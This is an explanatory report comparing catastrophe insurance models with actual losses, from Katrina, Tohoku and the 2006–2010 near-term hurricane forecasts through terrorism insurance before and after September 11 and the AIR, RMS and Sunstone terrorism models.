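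Repairs then cost more than the models assumed. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Disaster Recovery Case Studies* (2020) reports that the cost of building a new house rose 25%, from $80 to about $100 per square foot. Besides this demand surge, Ellingson lists three ways in which a very large disaster can increase insurers' losses: damage gets worse while owners wait for repairs, overworked insurers check claims less strictly, and political pressure may lead insurers to pay for damage that their policies exclude. In New Orleans, rain came in through broken roofs and air-conditioning ducts and sat for two weeks in the summer heat while residents were evacuated, so a modest leak could become a major claim.

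Insurers' data were often poor. An RMS executive quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Katrina indicates shortfalls of cat models* (2005) called the exposure data "outdated, incomplete, poorly resolved and miscoded." When AIR checked a sample of commercial properties, nine out of ten had a stated replacement value below the engineering estimate. More than half of the companies AIR analyzed had no construction or occupancy details for over a third of their policies. Some insurers had entered the floating casinos at Biloxi under the wrong building type. Lalonde suspects that much of the loss people blamed on demand surge was really undervaluation. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a repair costs more than the figure in the insurer's database.

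Although modelers have an interest in blaming the data, Clark, who by then ran her own consultancy, said in ProgramBusiness' *Katrina Drove Criticism Change and Innovation in Cat Models* that criticism of the models was partly justified because they underestimated losses in the Gulf region, particularly for certain types of construction. AIR staff also found hotels with little damage that had stayed closed because the whole region had shut down. The hotels' claims for lost income were legitimate, but the model had tied business interruption to physical damage.

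Lalonde's slides show that the exceedance curve from AIR's model before Katrina included hurricane losses as large as Katrina's and larger, and one simulated storm cost $51 billion. Clark thinks insurers relied too heavily on a single point on such curves, the probable maximum loss. If an insurer's Florida business determined that number, the insurer could take on much more business in Mississippi without changing the number much. The insurer Chubb lost $511 million, and its vice chairman said that both Chubb's loss and the industry's were far above what the models had suggested.

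### The Tohoku earthquake, 2011

The event set included losses as large as Katrina's, but it did not include the magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck off northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011. *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response* (Tabucchi and Grossi, 2012) reports that RMS had assumed a maximum magnitude of 8.3 for that section of the Japan Trench. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 11 times as much energy as one of 8.3. The Japanese agencies behind the national hazard maps had assumed a maximum of 8.4, and another modeling firm, EQECAT, had assumed 8.75.

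*Cat Modelers Reassess Quake Tsunami Risks After Japan Event* (PropertyCasualty360, 2011) reports that, at a webcast a month later, all three firms described the event as unexpected or unprecedented. But old documents and layers of sediment show that an earthquake in 869 produced a tsunami of about the same size. In *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine, 2013), an EQECAT manager said that scientists knew something of this earlier event but had not included it in the hazard maps, which relied mostly on recorded earthquakes. Japan's written record, though one of the longest in the world, was too short to set a maximum earthquake size.

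AIR Worldwide's *Unexpected Impacts Across Multiple Lines of Business* (2016) acknowledges that no widely available commercial model had explicitly included tsunami losses alongside those from shaking. AIR later estimated the two separately and attributed $8 billion to $9.7 billion of a total of $20 billion to $30 billion to the tsunami, according to its *Tohoku Earthquake*. Roughly a third or more of the insured loss therefore came from a hazard that the model had omitted.

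Despite this, estimates made after the event were fairly good. EQECAT's range was $12 billion to $25 billion, and RMS published a range of $21 billion to $34 billion a month after the earthquake. Swiss Re's *From peril to system* gives the insured loss as about $35 billion, though these totals do not all count the same lines of business. RMS no longer needed its event set, because it could map the shaking from instrument readings and the tsunami from the observed extent of the flooding. It then applied damage ratios to both. This accuracy did not help insurers that had relied on the model the year before, when the model gave a magnitude 9 earthquake no probability.

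Even the good total hid errors. Tabucchi and Grossi compare RMS's estimates with the losses reported a year later for three lines of business:

| Line of business (billion yen) | RMS estimate, April 2011 | Reported by April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Residential, excluding the government's share | 330–460 | 670 |
| Co-operative insurers | 540–710 | 890 |
| Life insurance | 250–670 | 201 |
| Sum of the three | 1,120–1,840 | 1,761 |

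The total was within its estimated range, although all three of its components were outside theirs. Residential claims were 46% above the top of their range, and life claims were 20% below the bottom of theirs. Tabucchi and Grossi conclude that RMS needed to review its estimates of how much property Japanese insurers covered. They attribute the error in the life insurance estimate to the difficulty of counting the dead after a tsunami. There was little public information on commercial and industrial claims, which RMS had considered the largest unknown.

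Other disasters exposed similar gaps in the event set. The 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles ruptured a fault that geologists had not mapped and cost insurers $12.5 billion (PropertyCasualty360, *ISO Sees '01 CAT Loss As $24 Billion*, 2002). Later in 2011, floods swamped factories in Thailand, which had no widely used flood model. Earthquakes in Christchurch, New Zealand, turned wet soil under buildings to liquid. AIR used findings from Christchurch when it added this effect, called liquefaction, to its Japanese model in 2013.

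### A five-year forecast and its score

All these comparisons begin with a disaster that somebody chose to study. The "near-term" hurricane models of 2006 come closer to a proper forward test, because modelers published their estimates in advance for a fixed period. The hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005 had cost insurers more than $80 billion, and Atlantic sea surface temperatures had been above average since 1995, so insurers wanted to know whether the long-term average was still a fair guide. AIR, EQECAT and RMS all issued models for 2006 through 2010 in which average annual US hurricane losses were 35% to 40% higher than in their standard models.

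The firms reached similar numbers using different methods. AIR forecast sea temperatures and used their past statistical relationship with hurricanes. RMS combined statistical analysis with the judgments of a panel of climate experts. RMS recommended the new hurricane rates for all standard uses of its model. It also submitted them to the Florida commission that reviews models used to set home insurance rates, but later withdrew the submission. After a second panel met that October, RMS kept its projection unchanged.

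Clark scored the forecasts after three seasons, in an article for Risk Management (2009), and again after all five. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* reports the final figures. Clark applied each firm's percentage increase to an assumed long-term average of $10 billion a year. The landfall numbers are similar approximations, because the firms had not published their own.

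| | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2008 ($ billion) | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |
| Insured losses, 2006–2010 ($ billion) | 50 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 15.2 |

AIR's total is the lowest because it cut its increase to 16% in 2007. Over the five years, actual losses were about a quarter of what the near-term models implied. The long-term average was also more than three times actual losses, so most of the error came from a quiet period that neither kind of model predicted.

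The number of landfalls is more informative than the losses, which depend heavily on where a storm hits. Four hurricanes made landfall in the five years. If hurricanes strike independently, the chance of four or fewer is about 7% at the long-term rate of 1.7 a year, and less than 1% at a rate 40% higher. Exactly four landfalls are about eight times as likely at the long-term rate as at the higher one. This is reasonable evidence against a large increase in landfalls, but it does not rule out a small one. The comparison is also a little unfair to RMS, which expected part of the extra loss to come from stronger hurricanes rather than more frequent ones.

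Clark had founded one of the three firms and now competed with all of them, so she had a stake in the results, but others reached similar ones. In *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010* (2009), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. recalls judging as early as 2007 that RMS's forecast was off track. AIR later called the rush to near-term models an overreaction. AIR Worldwide's *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* puts average annual losses for 2006 through 2014 at $4.7 billion, adjusted to 2015 property values, against $13.7 billion in AIR's standard model. AIR also had a stake, since it had issued one of the forecasts, although it had told clients even in 2006 that its standard model was more credible.

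AIR's explanation is that warm water affects how many storms form much more than how many reach the US. It says sea temperatures explain less than 1% of the variation in US hurricane landfalls. Steering winds, which nobody can predict more than a few days ahead, account for about 80% of the variation in storm tracks. The 2010 season had a near-record number of storms but caused no significant insured hurricane loss in the US.

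The modelers replied to Clark in January 2011. RMS told PropertyCasualty360 (2011) that she had confused a prediction for one five-year period with an estimate of the average over many such periods. EQECAT objected to her choice of starting date. US hurricane losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 through 2010, but about $15 billion a year from 2004 through 2010, slightly more than the $12 billion to $13 billion in the models.

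RMS is right that five years are too few to establish an average. But it had presented the rates as estimates for those particular years, and if testing them requires many five-year periods, insurers had little evidence for adopting them in 2006. EQECAT's argument is weaker, because the 2004 and 2005 seasons were the reason for the higher rates and so can't also be used to test them.

RMS kept its five-year rates but replaced the expert panel with a weighted average of 13 statistical models. After several quiet seasons, RMS (2017) announced that its forecast for 2017 through 2021 had fallen below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1% for all hurricanes and 6% for major ones. Modeled average losses in the US fell 16% from the previous forecast. The 2017 hurricane season, which included Irma and Maria, was one of the costliest on record.

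In *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018), RMS defended its forecast of a five-year average, which one bad season does not refute, and noted that it had put the risk of the most extreme losses above the long-term level. RMS also found that a quiet 2018 would keep the forecast below average, while a single major hurricane landfall in the US would push it slightly above. The forecast rests on very little evidence if one storm can reverse it. The rates for 2021 through 2025 rose again in every region, which Waters, in *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*, attributes largely to new data from 2019 and 2020.

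Forecasts for a few years ahead may be getting better. In November 2019, the UK's Met Office gave a probability of more than 95% that both Atlantic hurricane activity and insured US hurricane losses would be above average from 2020 through 2024. GOOS's *Impressive accuracy in multi-year Met Office hurricane predictions* presents this as a success. But it is only one forecast, and predicting that losses will be above average is easier than predicting that they will be 40% above average.

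### Modeled and actual losses today

The broadest comparison covers all natural perils and uses Verisk's global average annual loss of $171 billion. Actual insured losses averaged $134 billion over the last ten years and $139 billion over the last five (Rosanes 2026, *Insurers must brace for $171 billion in annual cat losses, study finds*). Actual losses have therefore been about 20% below the model's average.

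That comparison is misleading because the $171 billion is based on today's buildings and prices. Verisk's figure was $59 billion in 2012, and it rose by $19 billion in the past year. Verisk attributes this partly to continued growth in property and insured values (Howard 2026, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*). Changes to the models, including their treatment of climate and demand surge, also contributed.

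A fairer test would compare each year's losses with the average that Verisk was publishing at the time. Assuming that average grew at a steady rate from $59 billion in 2012 to $152 billion in 2025, its mean from 2016 through 2025 was about $112 billion. Actual losses, at $134 billion a year, would then be about 20% above the model. The gap would be smaller if the $134 billion has already been adjusted for inflation. The same ten years can make the models look too high or too low, depending on which version the analyst uses.

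The average also depends less on hurricanes than it once did. Severe thunderstorms now account for 40% of it, tropical cyclones for 27%, earthquakes for 10% and wildfires for 6%. In 2025 no hurricane made landfall in the US, yet global insured losses exceeded $100 billion for the sixth year in a row. A ten-year total tests the thunderstorm part of the model much better than the earthquake part.

The Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles were among the largest losses of 2025. Verisk says they fell within its modeled range. That is a better result than for the Tohoku earthquake, which fell outside every firm's range, but Verisk's claim is weak without a return period.

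### Corrections and repeated errors

Insurers have become much better at surviving large disasters. Churney and Ma report that only three very small Florida companies became insolvent after the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, none of them because of Katrina, even though Katrina cost far more than Andrew. Models helped insurers decide how much capital and reinsurance they needed, a decision that did not require exact estimates.

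Modelers have also expanded their models after disasters. They added repair delays and claims inflation after Katrina. After Tohoku, AIR added tsunamis and liquefaction to its Japanese model, and EQECAT planned to raise the maximum magnitude to 9 or more on similar faults around the world. AIR also began to supply "extreme disaster scenarios", which are plausible events that its simulations may not capture. It deliberately gives them no probability.

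Most of these additions came after a disaster showed the need for them. Exposure data have also remained a problem. The 2026 Insurance Journal review still describes portfolios with outdated values and buildings in the wrong construction class. First estimates of a loss, including official ones, also tend to be too low. In a chart from RMS (2009) of initial and updated Property Claim Services figures for ten hurricanes, the figure for Hurricane Ike in 2008 rose more than most.

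Clark said after Katrina that the models had improved but that their loss estimates were about as uncertain as before. Current estimates for a repeat of Andrew suggest that the uncertainty is still considerable. In 2012 AIR put the insured loss at $56.7 billion. By 2026 Verisk and RMS put it at roughly $100 billion, while Clark's firm estimated $70 billion. All three firms know Andrew's path and approximate wind speeds, so the $30 billion difference comes mainly from their assumptions about the buildings in its path and how much damage those buildings would suffer.

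## Why did insurers charge almost nothing for terrorism before September 11, 2001?

Before September 11, 2001, insurers used catastrophe models only for natural hazards. They also covered terrorism, but no model vendor had an event set for it, and insurers did not price it separately in most policies.

### Cover by default

Early property policies covered only the causes of loss they named, such as fire. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) reports that US insurers moved in the 1930s to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause of loss they do not exclude. These policies usually excluded war, flood and earthquake, but not terrorism. IRMI's *Attack on America* notes that even the older policies could cover an attack, because terrorism can count as vandalism. Nearly every US business with property insurance therefore had "silent" cover for terrorism,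 meaning that its policy covered terrorism without mentioning it.

In February 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that before September 11 insurers had thought the risk of terrorism too low to identify or price separately. Kunreuther and Pauly describe how an insurer could still have included such risks in the price of an all-perils policy. It would estimate losses from causes with good data, then add an allowance for everything else, based on past losses from unlisted causes. They know of no evidence that insurers used this method. Even if insurers had, the allowance for terrorism would have been close to zero after a decade with few such losses.

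One of the few visible prices for terrorism cover comes from O'Hare Airport in Chicago. *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* (Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, 2018) reports that the airport had $750 million of cover before the attacks for $125,000 a year. That premium would be fair if an attack that used up the whole amount had a 1 in 6,000 chance of happening each year. After the attacks, insurers offered only $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, which implies a chance of about 1 in 22 on the same basis. The price per dollar of cover had risen 276-fold. Fear and a shortage of capital probably explain much of the second price, and neither price is good evidence of the true rate.

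Warren Buffett wrote in his 2001 shareholder letter that the whole industry had made the mistake of focusing on "experience, rather than exposure" (Buffett, 2002). General Re, a reinsurer owned by his company Berkshire Hathaway, had priced property cover for windstorm, fire, explosion and earthquake because those had caused the losses in its records. Buffett admitted that he had seen the danger before the attacks, in which Berkshire lost more than $2 billion, but had not acted on it.

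### The worst case for one site

Insurers had estimated how much they could lose at the World Trade Center. For large buildings, underwriters use a probable maximum loss, here meaning the largest claim they expect under unfavorable but not extreme circumstances. Hans-Jürgen Schinzler, then chairman of the reinsurer Munich Re, says in *Insurance and September 11* (Liedtke and Courbage, 2002) that some insurers assumed damage to no more than ten floors. He says Munich Re's own figure was almost three times as high, but that was still only about a quarter of one 110-story tower.

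The estimate also determined how much cover an insurer would sell. If an underwriter was willing to risk $50 million on one building and put the worst case at 10% of its value, the insurer could sell $500 million of cover. It would then owe ten times its intended maximum if the building was destroyed. Schinzler reports that primary insurers' losses at the World Trade Center were many times higher than they had calculated, and that reinsurers that had agreed to pay a fixed share of their claims had the same problem.

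The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, made a similar judgment and had insured the complex for about $1.5 billion. A spokesperson for the Insurance Information Institute, quoted in Collinson's *Biggest insurance catastrophe in history* (2001), said that people had considered the loss of both towers too unlikely to insure against.

### Warnings from London, New York and Oklahoma City

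The Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed London's financial district in April 1992 and again in April 1993. *Terrorism Risk* (Hartwig and Wilkinson, 2011) puts the insured property losses at $826 million and $1.1 billion in 2010 dollars. Reinsurers withdrew from terrorism cover in Britain, and insurers then refused to offer it. In 1993 Britain created Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer to which insurers could pass their terrorism risk for property damage and business interruption. The government agreed to pay if the pool ran out of money. Insurers had already stopped covering terrorism in South Africa and Northern Ireland after attacks in the 1970s, and public schemes had replaced their cover.

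In February 1993, between the two London bombs, terrorists exploded a truck bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center, killing six people and closing the towers for weeks. Insurers paid $510 million, or $770 million in 2010 dollars. The Oklahoma City bomb of April 1995 killed 168 people and damaged 324 buildings within a 16-block radius, which should have warned insurers about losses in neighboring property. But Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther note that the federal government owned and self-insured the main building. Private insurers paid only $125 million of roughly $650 million in damage.

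Britain's market changed and America's did not, although the 1993 New York bomb cost nearly as much as the 1992 London one. The IRA was conducting a campaign, so British insurers could expect more bombs, while American insurers saw isolated attacks by people with unrelated aims. Schinzler says that the industry graded countries by their political stability and record of attacks, and generally covered terrorism in those it considered stable. The World Trade Center towers had also survived the 1993 bomb, which seemed to confirm that terrorists could do no more damage than an ordinary fire or explosion.

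Kunreuther and Pauly offer the behavioral explanation that insurers treat any event below some threshold probability as if it could not happen. This fits the sudden change after 2001, when insurers went from ignoring terrorism to refusing to cover it. It is less useful for prediction because nobody measured the threshold beforehand.

Competition also discouraged higher prices. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) cites a survey in which prices for some kinds of insurance had fallen for nearly a decade before 1998. Schinzler says that clients kept demanding broader cover and that insurers could hardly refuse. An insurer that charged extra for terrorism, or excluded it, would have risked losing business to competitors that did neither.

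Past US losses would have justified only a small charge. The two US bombings cost insurers $635 million, or about $80 million a year over the eight years from 1993 through 2000. If we assume a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack costing $32.5 billion, that would have added $325 million to the average annual loss. Most of a sensible price would therefore have been for an event that had never happened.

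### What September 11 cost insurers

The two best-known breakdowns come from the Insurance Information Institute. Its chief economist, Robert Hartwig, published the first in Liedtke and Courbage's volume, and the second appeared in 2011.

| Line of insurance ($ billion) | Estimate in 2002 | Estimate in 2011, in 2001 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Twin towers, property | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Other property | 6.0 | 6.0 |
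| Business interruption | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Workers' compensation | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Other liability | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Aircraft | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Event cancellation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Life | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 40.2 | 32.5 |

(The second column adds up to slightly less than its total because of rounding.)

The towers account for only 11% of the later total, and business interruption for a third. Nearly all of the reduction between the two estimates comes from liability and life insurance. In 2002 the consulting firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin expected liability claims of $5 billion to $20 billion, but the later figure is $4 billion.

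Unlike first estimates of hurricane losses, several early estimates for September 11 were too high. RMS expected losses of up to $52 billion. PropertyCasualty360's *Total World Trade Center Losses Still Far From Settled* (2002) reports that most analysts had dropped an early estimate of $70 billion to $100 billion because more people had survived than first feared.

The totals in circulation look inconsistent, but most of them differ only in scope or in the year of the dollars:

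| Published total | Scope | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $20.3 billion | Property and business interruption | 2002 estimate, not adjusted |
| $40.2 billion | All lines, early estimate | 2002 estimate, not adjusted |
| $32.5 billion | All lines, later estimate | 2001 |
| $40.0 billion | All lines, later estimate | 2010 |
| Nearly $45 billion | All lines, later estimate | 2016 |
| About $59 billion | All lines | 2024 |

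The first figure is from Property Claim Services. Its estimates for the attack leave out liability, workers' compensation, aviation and life insurance, according to Verisk's *ISO's Property Claim Services Estimates 2001 Catastrophe Losses at $24 Billion*. Hartwig's 2002 breakdown gives a similar amount, $20.5 billion, for the lines that figure covers. The two totals of about $40 billion agree by coincidence, because inflation to 2010 offset the fall in the estimate. An Insurance Journal interview with Hartwig describes the $32.5 billion as "today's dollars", although it is in 2001 dollars.

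The Federal Insurance Office gave the loss as $59 billion in its June 2026 report. This is probably the same loss as the $32.5 billion figure at newer prices, because US consumer prices rose by about 77% between 2001 and 2024, which would bring $32.5 billion to about $58 billion. The office says reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the loss. Hartwig's 2002 figures give the same share, with $27 billion of reinsurance against a loss of $40.2 billion.

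### Why the loss was larger than insurers had assumed

Burning jet fuel spread fire through floors that were supposed to contain it, and both towers collapsed. Debris and fire damaged about 100 other buildings. Some 1,200 firms had offices in the complex, and many more nearby lost income because the authorities closed the streets or because power, gas and telephone services failed.

Insurers often did not know how much they covered around the World Trade Center. *Managing Risk in the Aftermath of the World Trade Center Catastrophe* (2002), a paper from RMS, estimates that the industry had understated its exposure in and around the complex by as much as 40%. Insurers tracked the property they covered on the scale of a hurricane or an earthquake, which was too coarse to show their exposure within a few city blocks. RMS valued the insured commercial property within 1,000 meters of a point in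 lower Manhattan at almost $50 billion, not counting business interruption.

The September 11 attacks produced few claims for such a large loss. Property Claim Services counted 51,000, against 700,000 for Hurricane Andrew. The average claim was about $400,000, compared with $22,000 for Andrew.

Claims also came from kinds of insurance that had never had a catastrophe. RMS expected about half of the total to come from liability, life, workers' compensation and similar cover, compared with about 5% in the Californian earthquakes of 1989 and 1994. In the 2011 breakdown, the share is closer to a third. Insurers usually managed these lines in separate departments. An underwriter might price workers' compensation from an employer's payroll, state and industry without knowing which building the employees worked in, while a colleague insured that building.

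Aviation liability could have cost insurers much more, but Congress capped the airlines' liability within two weeks of the attacks and set up a fund that paid $7 billion to victims and their families, as Lynch (2026) recounts in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*.

### One occurrence or two

The developer Larry Silverstein had leased the towers weeks before the attack. His company had arranged $3.55 billion of cover per occurrence from 22 insurers. The insurers owed at most $3.55 billion if the two crashes counted as one occurrence, and at most $7.1 billion if they counted as two.

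The contracts did not settle the question because most were unfinished. Insurers had agreed to provide cover before the wording was final, and according to *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011), only Allianz had issued a final policy. Two draft forms were in circulation. One defined "occurrence" in a way that favored the insurers, while the other had a broad definition or none.

Swiss Re, one of the largest insurers involved, argued that the complex had been destroyed only once. According to Insurance Journal (2002), it also said that Silverstein had valued the property at $5 billion but refused to pay for that much cover. Swiss Re was a party to the dispute, so its account is not neutral. In September 2002 three insurers won a ruling that the attack was one event. In December 2004 a jury found that it was two events under the policies of nine other insurers, a verdict worth up to $2.2 billion to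 Silverstein, as Bagli (2004) reported. Lynch gives the final payment as $4.55 billion, $1 billion more than the limit for one occurrence.

That extra $1 billion was purely a coverage error, since the buildings and the damage were the same under either reading. It was small compared with the $32.5 billion total. A decision on the war exclusion could have mattered far more, because President Bush called the attacks acts of war and nearly every commercial property policy excluded war. Hartwig reports that insurers soon concluded that a court would probably not apply the exclusion, because the United States was not formally at war with any nation that morning.

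### A missing model

RMS's model of US hurricanes, earthquakes and thunderstorms estimated the industry's 1-in-100-year loss at $53 billion. The model could not give a meaningful return period for September 11 because its simulated events included no attacks, although a loss of that size would have looked like a fairly ordinary bad year by its estimates. The model was still useful because insurers held capital and reinsurance against natural disasters of this size, and could use them to pay for a man-made one. By July 2002 no primary insurer had failed because of the attack, and only one reinsurer had, Taisei of Japan.

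Insurers had no models of how often terrorist attacks would occur before September 11, so the attacks are not evidence that such models underestimated frequency. They do show that the estimate of ten damaged floors, which came from a deterministic scenario, was far too low.

A terrorism model built in 2000 might not have helped insurers much. In 2010 dollars, the September 11 property loss was about 21 times that of the 1993 London bomb, the costliest earlier attack. A modeler who relied on past losses would have simulated truck bombs, and insurers might have started to charge for terrorism without accounting for the collapse of both towers. The builders of AIR's 2002 model already knew that such an attack was possible.

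## What did terrorism models project after 2001, and what happened?

AIR Worldwide released the first commercial terrorism model in September 2002, and RMS developed a rival the same year. A reinsurance broker later built Sunstone, the third model in common use. Insurers have therefore had estimates of how often terrorists would strike for most of the time since the 2001 attacks. But the vendors published few of their numbers, so any comparison with actual losses has to rely on incomplete data.

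Mitchell and Silke's article is the fullest public account of the three models. They worked from the vendors' technical documents, some of which date from 2012 and 2014, so some details may have changed. Mitchell is a vice-president at Guy Carpenter, the broker that now owns Sunstone, but they criticize Sunstone at least as much as its competitors.

### How the models set attack frequencies

AIR's model, now called Touchstone and sold by Verisk, relies on a panel of former officials from the FBI, the CIA and the US Departments of Defense and Energy. Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003) describes how AIR combined their opinions by the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and receive anonymous feedback. The panel estimated attack rates by group, weapon, type of target and city. Seaquist's *AIR Terrorism Loss Estimation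 Model* (2002) shows how the software then spreads these rates over individual landmarks, with extra weight for "trophy" buildings. Each landmark gets a yearly rate for each type of attack, such as a car bomb, truck bomb or plane crash. In later versions, the panel also breaks each kind of plot into steps and estimates the skill, time and resources each step needs and its chance of success.

RMS estimates the number of successful attacks separately from where and how they happen. RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011) lists three inputs for the number: how many large attacks terrorists plan each year, the share that the authorities fail to stop, and a suppression factor, which lowers the chance of another attack after a successful one has led to tighter security. For the US, RMS assumed that terrorists would plan an average of four attacks a year, with a practical maximum of about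 ten, and that 80% to 90% of planned attacks would fail.

RMS then assigns each scenario a conditional probability, meaning its share of all successful attacks, based on the weapon, the city and the type of target. Suppose that 5% of successful attacks are truck bombs, 40% of those are in New York and 10% of those hit a certain type of office building. That scenario makes up 0.2% of successful attacks, so if terrorists succeed once every two years, it happens about once in 1,000 years. An error in the estimated number of successful attacks changes the frequency of every scenario by the same factor. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which have almost no record of use, RMS instead estimates the likelihood of each step in an attack, such as acquiring the material.

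Sunstone starts from the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks worldwide. It weights each attack by age: 0.65 for the last five years, 0.25 for five to ten years ago, 0.08 for 10 to 25 years ago and 0.02 for anything older. In Mitchell and Silke's example, a region with two small bombings of police stations, in 2018 and 1990, gets a score of 0.67 for that combination of weapon and target. The score determines the combination's share of the region's total attack frequency, which depends on the number of attacks in the previous year. Analysts can raise or lower the result by up to 20%.

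These weights make the model responsive to recent events, but an attack loses about 60% of its influence when it passes its fifth anniversary, even if the threat has not changed. Under the published scheme, the September 11 attacks have had a weight of only 0.02 since September 2026.

| | AIR/Verisk Touchstone | RMS | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for frequency | Expert panel | Plots, failure rate and response to attacks | Past attacks weighted by age |
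| Treatment of foiled plots | Experts estimate the chance of success | Explicit failure rate | No numerical allowance |
| Possible targets | About 300,000 | About 7,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Area with attack probabilities | US | US and cities in six other countries | Worldwide |

All three models depend on judgment, although RMS has presented its method as an alternative to expert opinion. Mitchell and Silke point out that attack records mostly contain plots that at least partly succeeded. Without access to every country's secret intelligence, a modeler can't know how many plots the authorities stopped. RMS considers this less of a problem because a plot that reaches court leaves a public record.

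### What the modelers published

AIR announced its model without a dollar estimate of US losses. The loss curves in Seaquist's slides show return periods but no loss amounts. He told Insurance Journal that the distribution of attacks among targets mattered more than their frequency. That may be true for an insurer choosing between two buildings, but not for one setting its overall price for terrorism cover.

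The earliest public numbers came from AIR's parent company, ISO, which calculates loss costs (the part of a premium that pays for expected claims) for US insurers. Hays (2003) reports in *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored* that ISO used AIR's model to sort cities into three tiers, with New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco at the top. New York's insurance superintendent objected that the city's rates would be 150% above those elsewhere, and told legislators, "We don't allow modeling in New York." The insurer AIG called the method flawed because it was static, while terrorists would move on from well-protected targets.

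New York and ISO then negotiated a lower figure. According to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003), they agreed on 3 cents per $100 of insured commercial property in Manhattan below 59th Street, and 1.8 cents in the rest of the city. The Manhattan rate is an expected loss of $300 a year on a $1 million building. On $50 billion of property, roughly what RMS had estimated for the area around one point in lower Manhattan, the expected loss is $15 million a year. If a $5 billion attack were the only possible loss, that would imply one attack about every 333 years.

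More than twenty years without such an attack are no evidence against that rate. Besides the model, the rate reflected bargaining by regulators, who had brought it down, and ISO's allowance for the share of losses that the government would pay. Claims Journal reports that ISO raised its loss costs in most states when it reviewed them in 2004, because many cities and counties moved from the lowest tier to the middle one. The change had more to do with the wide area that a chemical or nuclear attack could affect than with any new attack.

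Claims Journal's *RMS Model Reports Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005) reported that RMS also expected the risk of extreme losses to rise over the next five years. In February 2006, Insurance Journal quoted RMS's director of terrorism research as saying that near-term US risk had fallen since 2002, but that the possibility of larger attacks would increase over time. No extreme loss occurred in the five years covered by the 2005 forecast, but a forecast of rising risk is almost impossible to refute if it gives no probability.

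The same article gives three scenario losses from AIR: almost $12 billion for a delivery truck bomb in a major US city, $40 billion for a large truck bomb and $85 billion for a chemical attack. Even the smallest is about ten times the property loss from the 1993 London bomb, the most costly attack before September 11. That estimate could still be right, because a dense American business district could contain far more insured property. But no truck bomb has exploded in such a district since, so nobody has been able to check the estimate against a real loss.

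The closest public figures to an average annual loss come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what the federal terrorism insurance backstop will cost taxpayers. In 2005 the CBO used RMS's model to compare ways of dividing losses between insurers and the government. It projected that extending the backstop for two years, through 2007, would cost the government $1.5 billion over ten years, Insurance Journal reported. A 10% chance of an attack costing the government $15 billion, for example, would produce that average. Even if the estimate was right, there was a good chance that no such attack would happen during the extension. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected $3.1 billion of federal spending for the decade after the 2015 renewal, also an average over many possible outcomes.

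RMS published its most detailed results during the debate over that renewal, in the white paper *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, which PropertyCasualty360 (2013) covered in December 2013. RMS simulated more than 90,000 attacks. It found that terrorism losses were comparable with those from severe winter storms and thunderstorms at return periods of 100, 250 and 500 years, and with hurricane and earthquake losses at longer return periods. The paper shows these losses in bar charts without printed values. New York accounted for 41% of the average annual loss and Chicago for 15%, but RMS gave no dollar figure for the average.

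Even those results were not projections of insurers' claims. RMS ignored policy terms, treated all property as insured against terrorism although only about 60% of buyers took the cover, and assumed that attacks happen when buildings are full. Each choice would raise the modeled losses above what insurers would pay.

A comparison of averages could prove little because yearly losses vary so much. In the white paper, RMS put the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the yearly loss divided by its average, at almost six. If years are independent, the average of 23 years of losses would have a standard deviation of about 1.25 times the true average. An insurer would need about 144 years of data to reduce this to half the true average.

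Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks make up about half of RMS's simulated events and most of its largest losses. RMS estimated $530 billion for a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Chicago and $216 billion for a large anthrax attack on Philadelphia. Seaquist, writing for AIR in 2011, estimated that a single attack of this kind in New York could cost insurers more than $750 billion. Insurers cannot tell from past losses whether to expect a $530 billion event once in 10,000 years, which would add $53 million to the average annual loss, or once in 1,000 years, which would add $530 million.

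### What insurers lost

A proper comparison would use insured losses for each year since 2002. Only a few general statements and upper limits are available, but they agree that the amounts were small. The modeling firm RMS, in *The Rise and Stall of Terrorism Insurance* (2016), calls insurance payouts since September 11 negligible, although terrorists were carrying out hundreds of attacks a year worldwide. In 2023, Mitchell and Silke still saw few significant losses.

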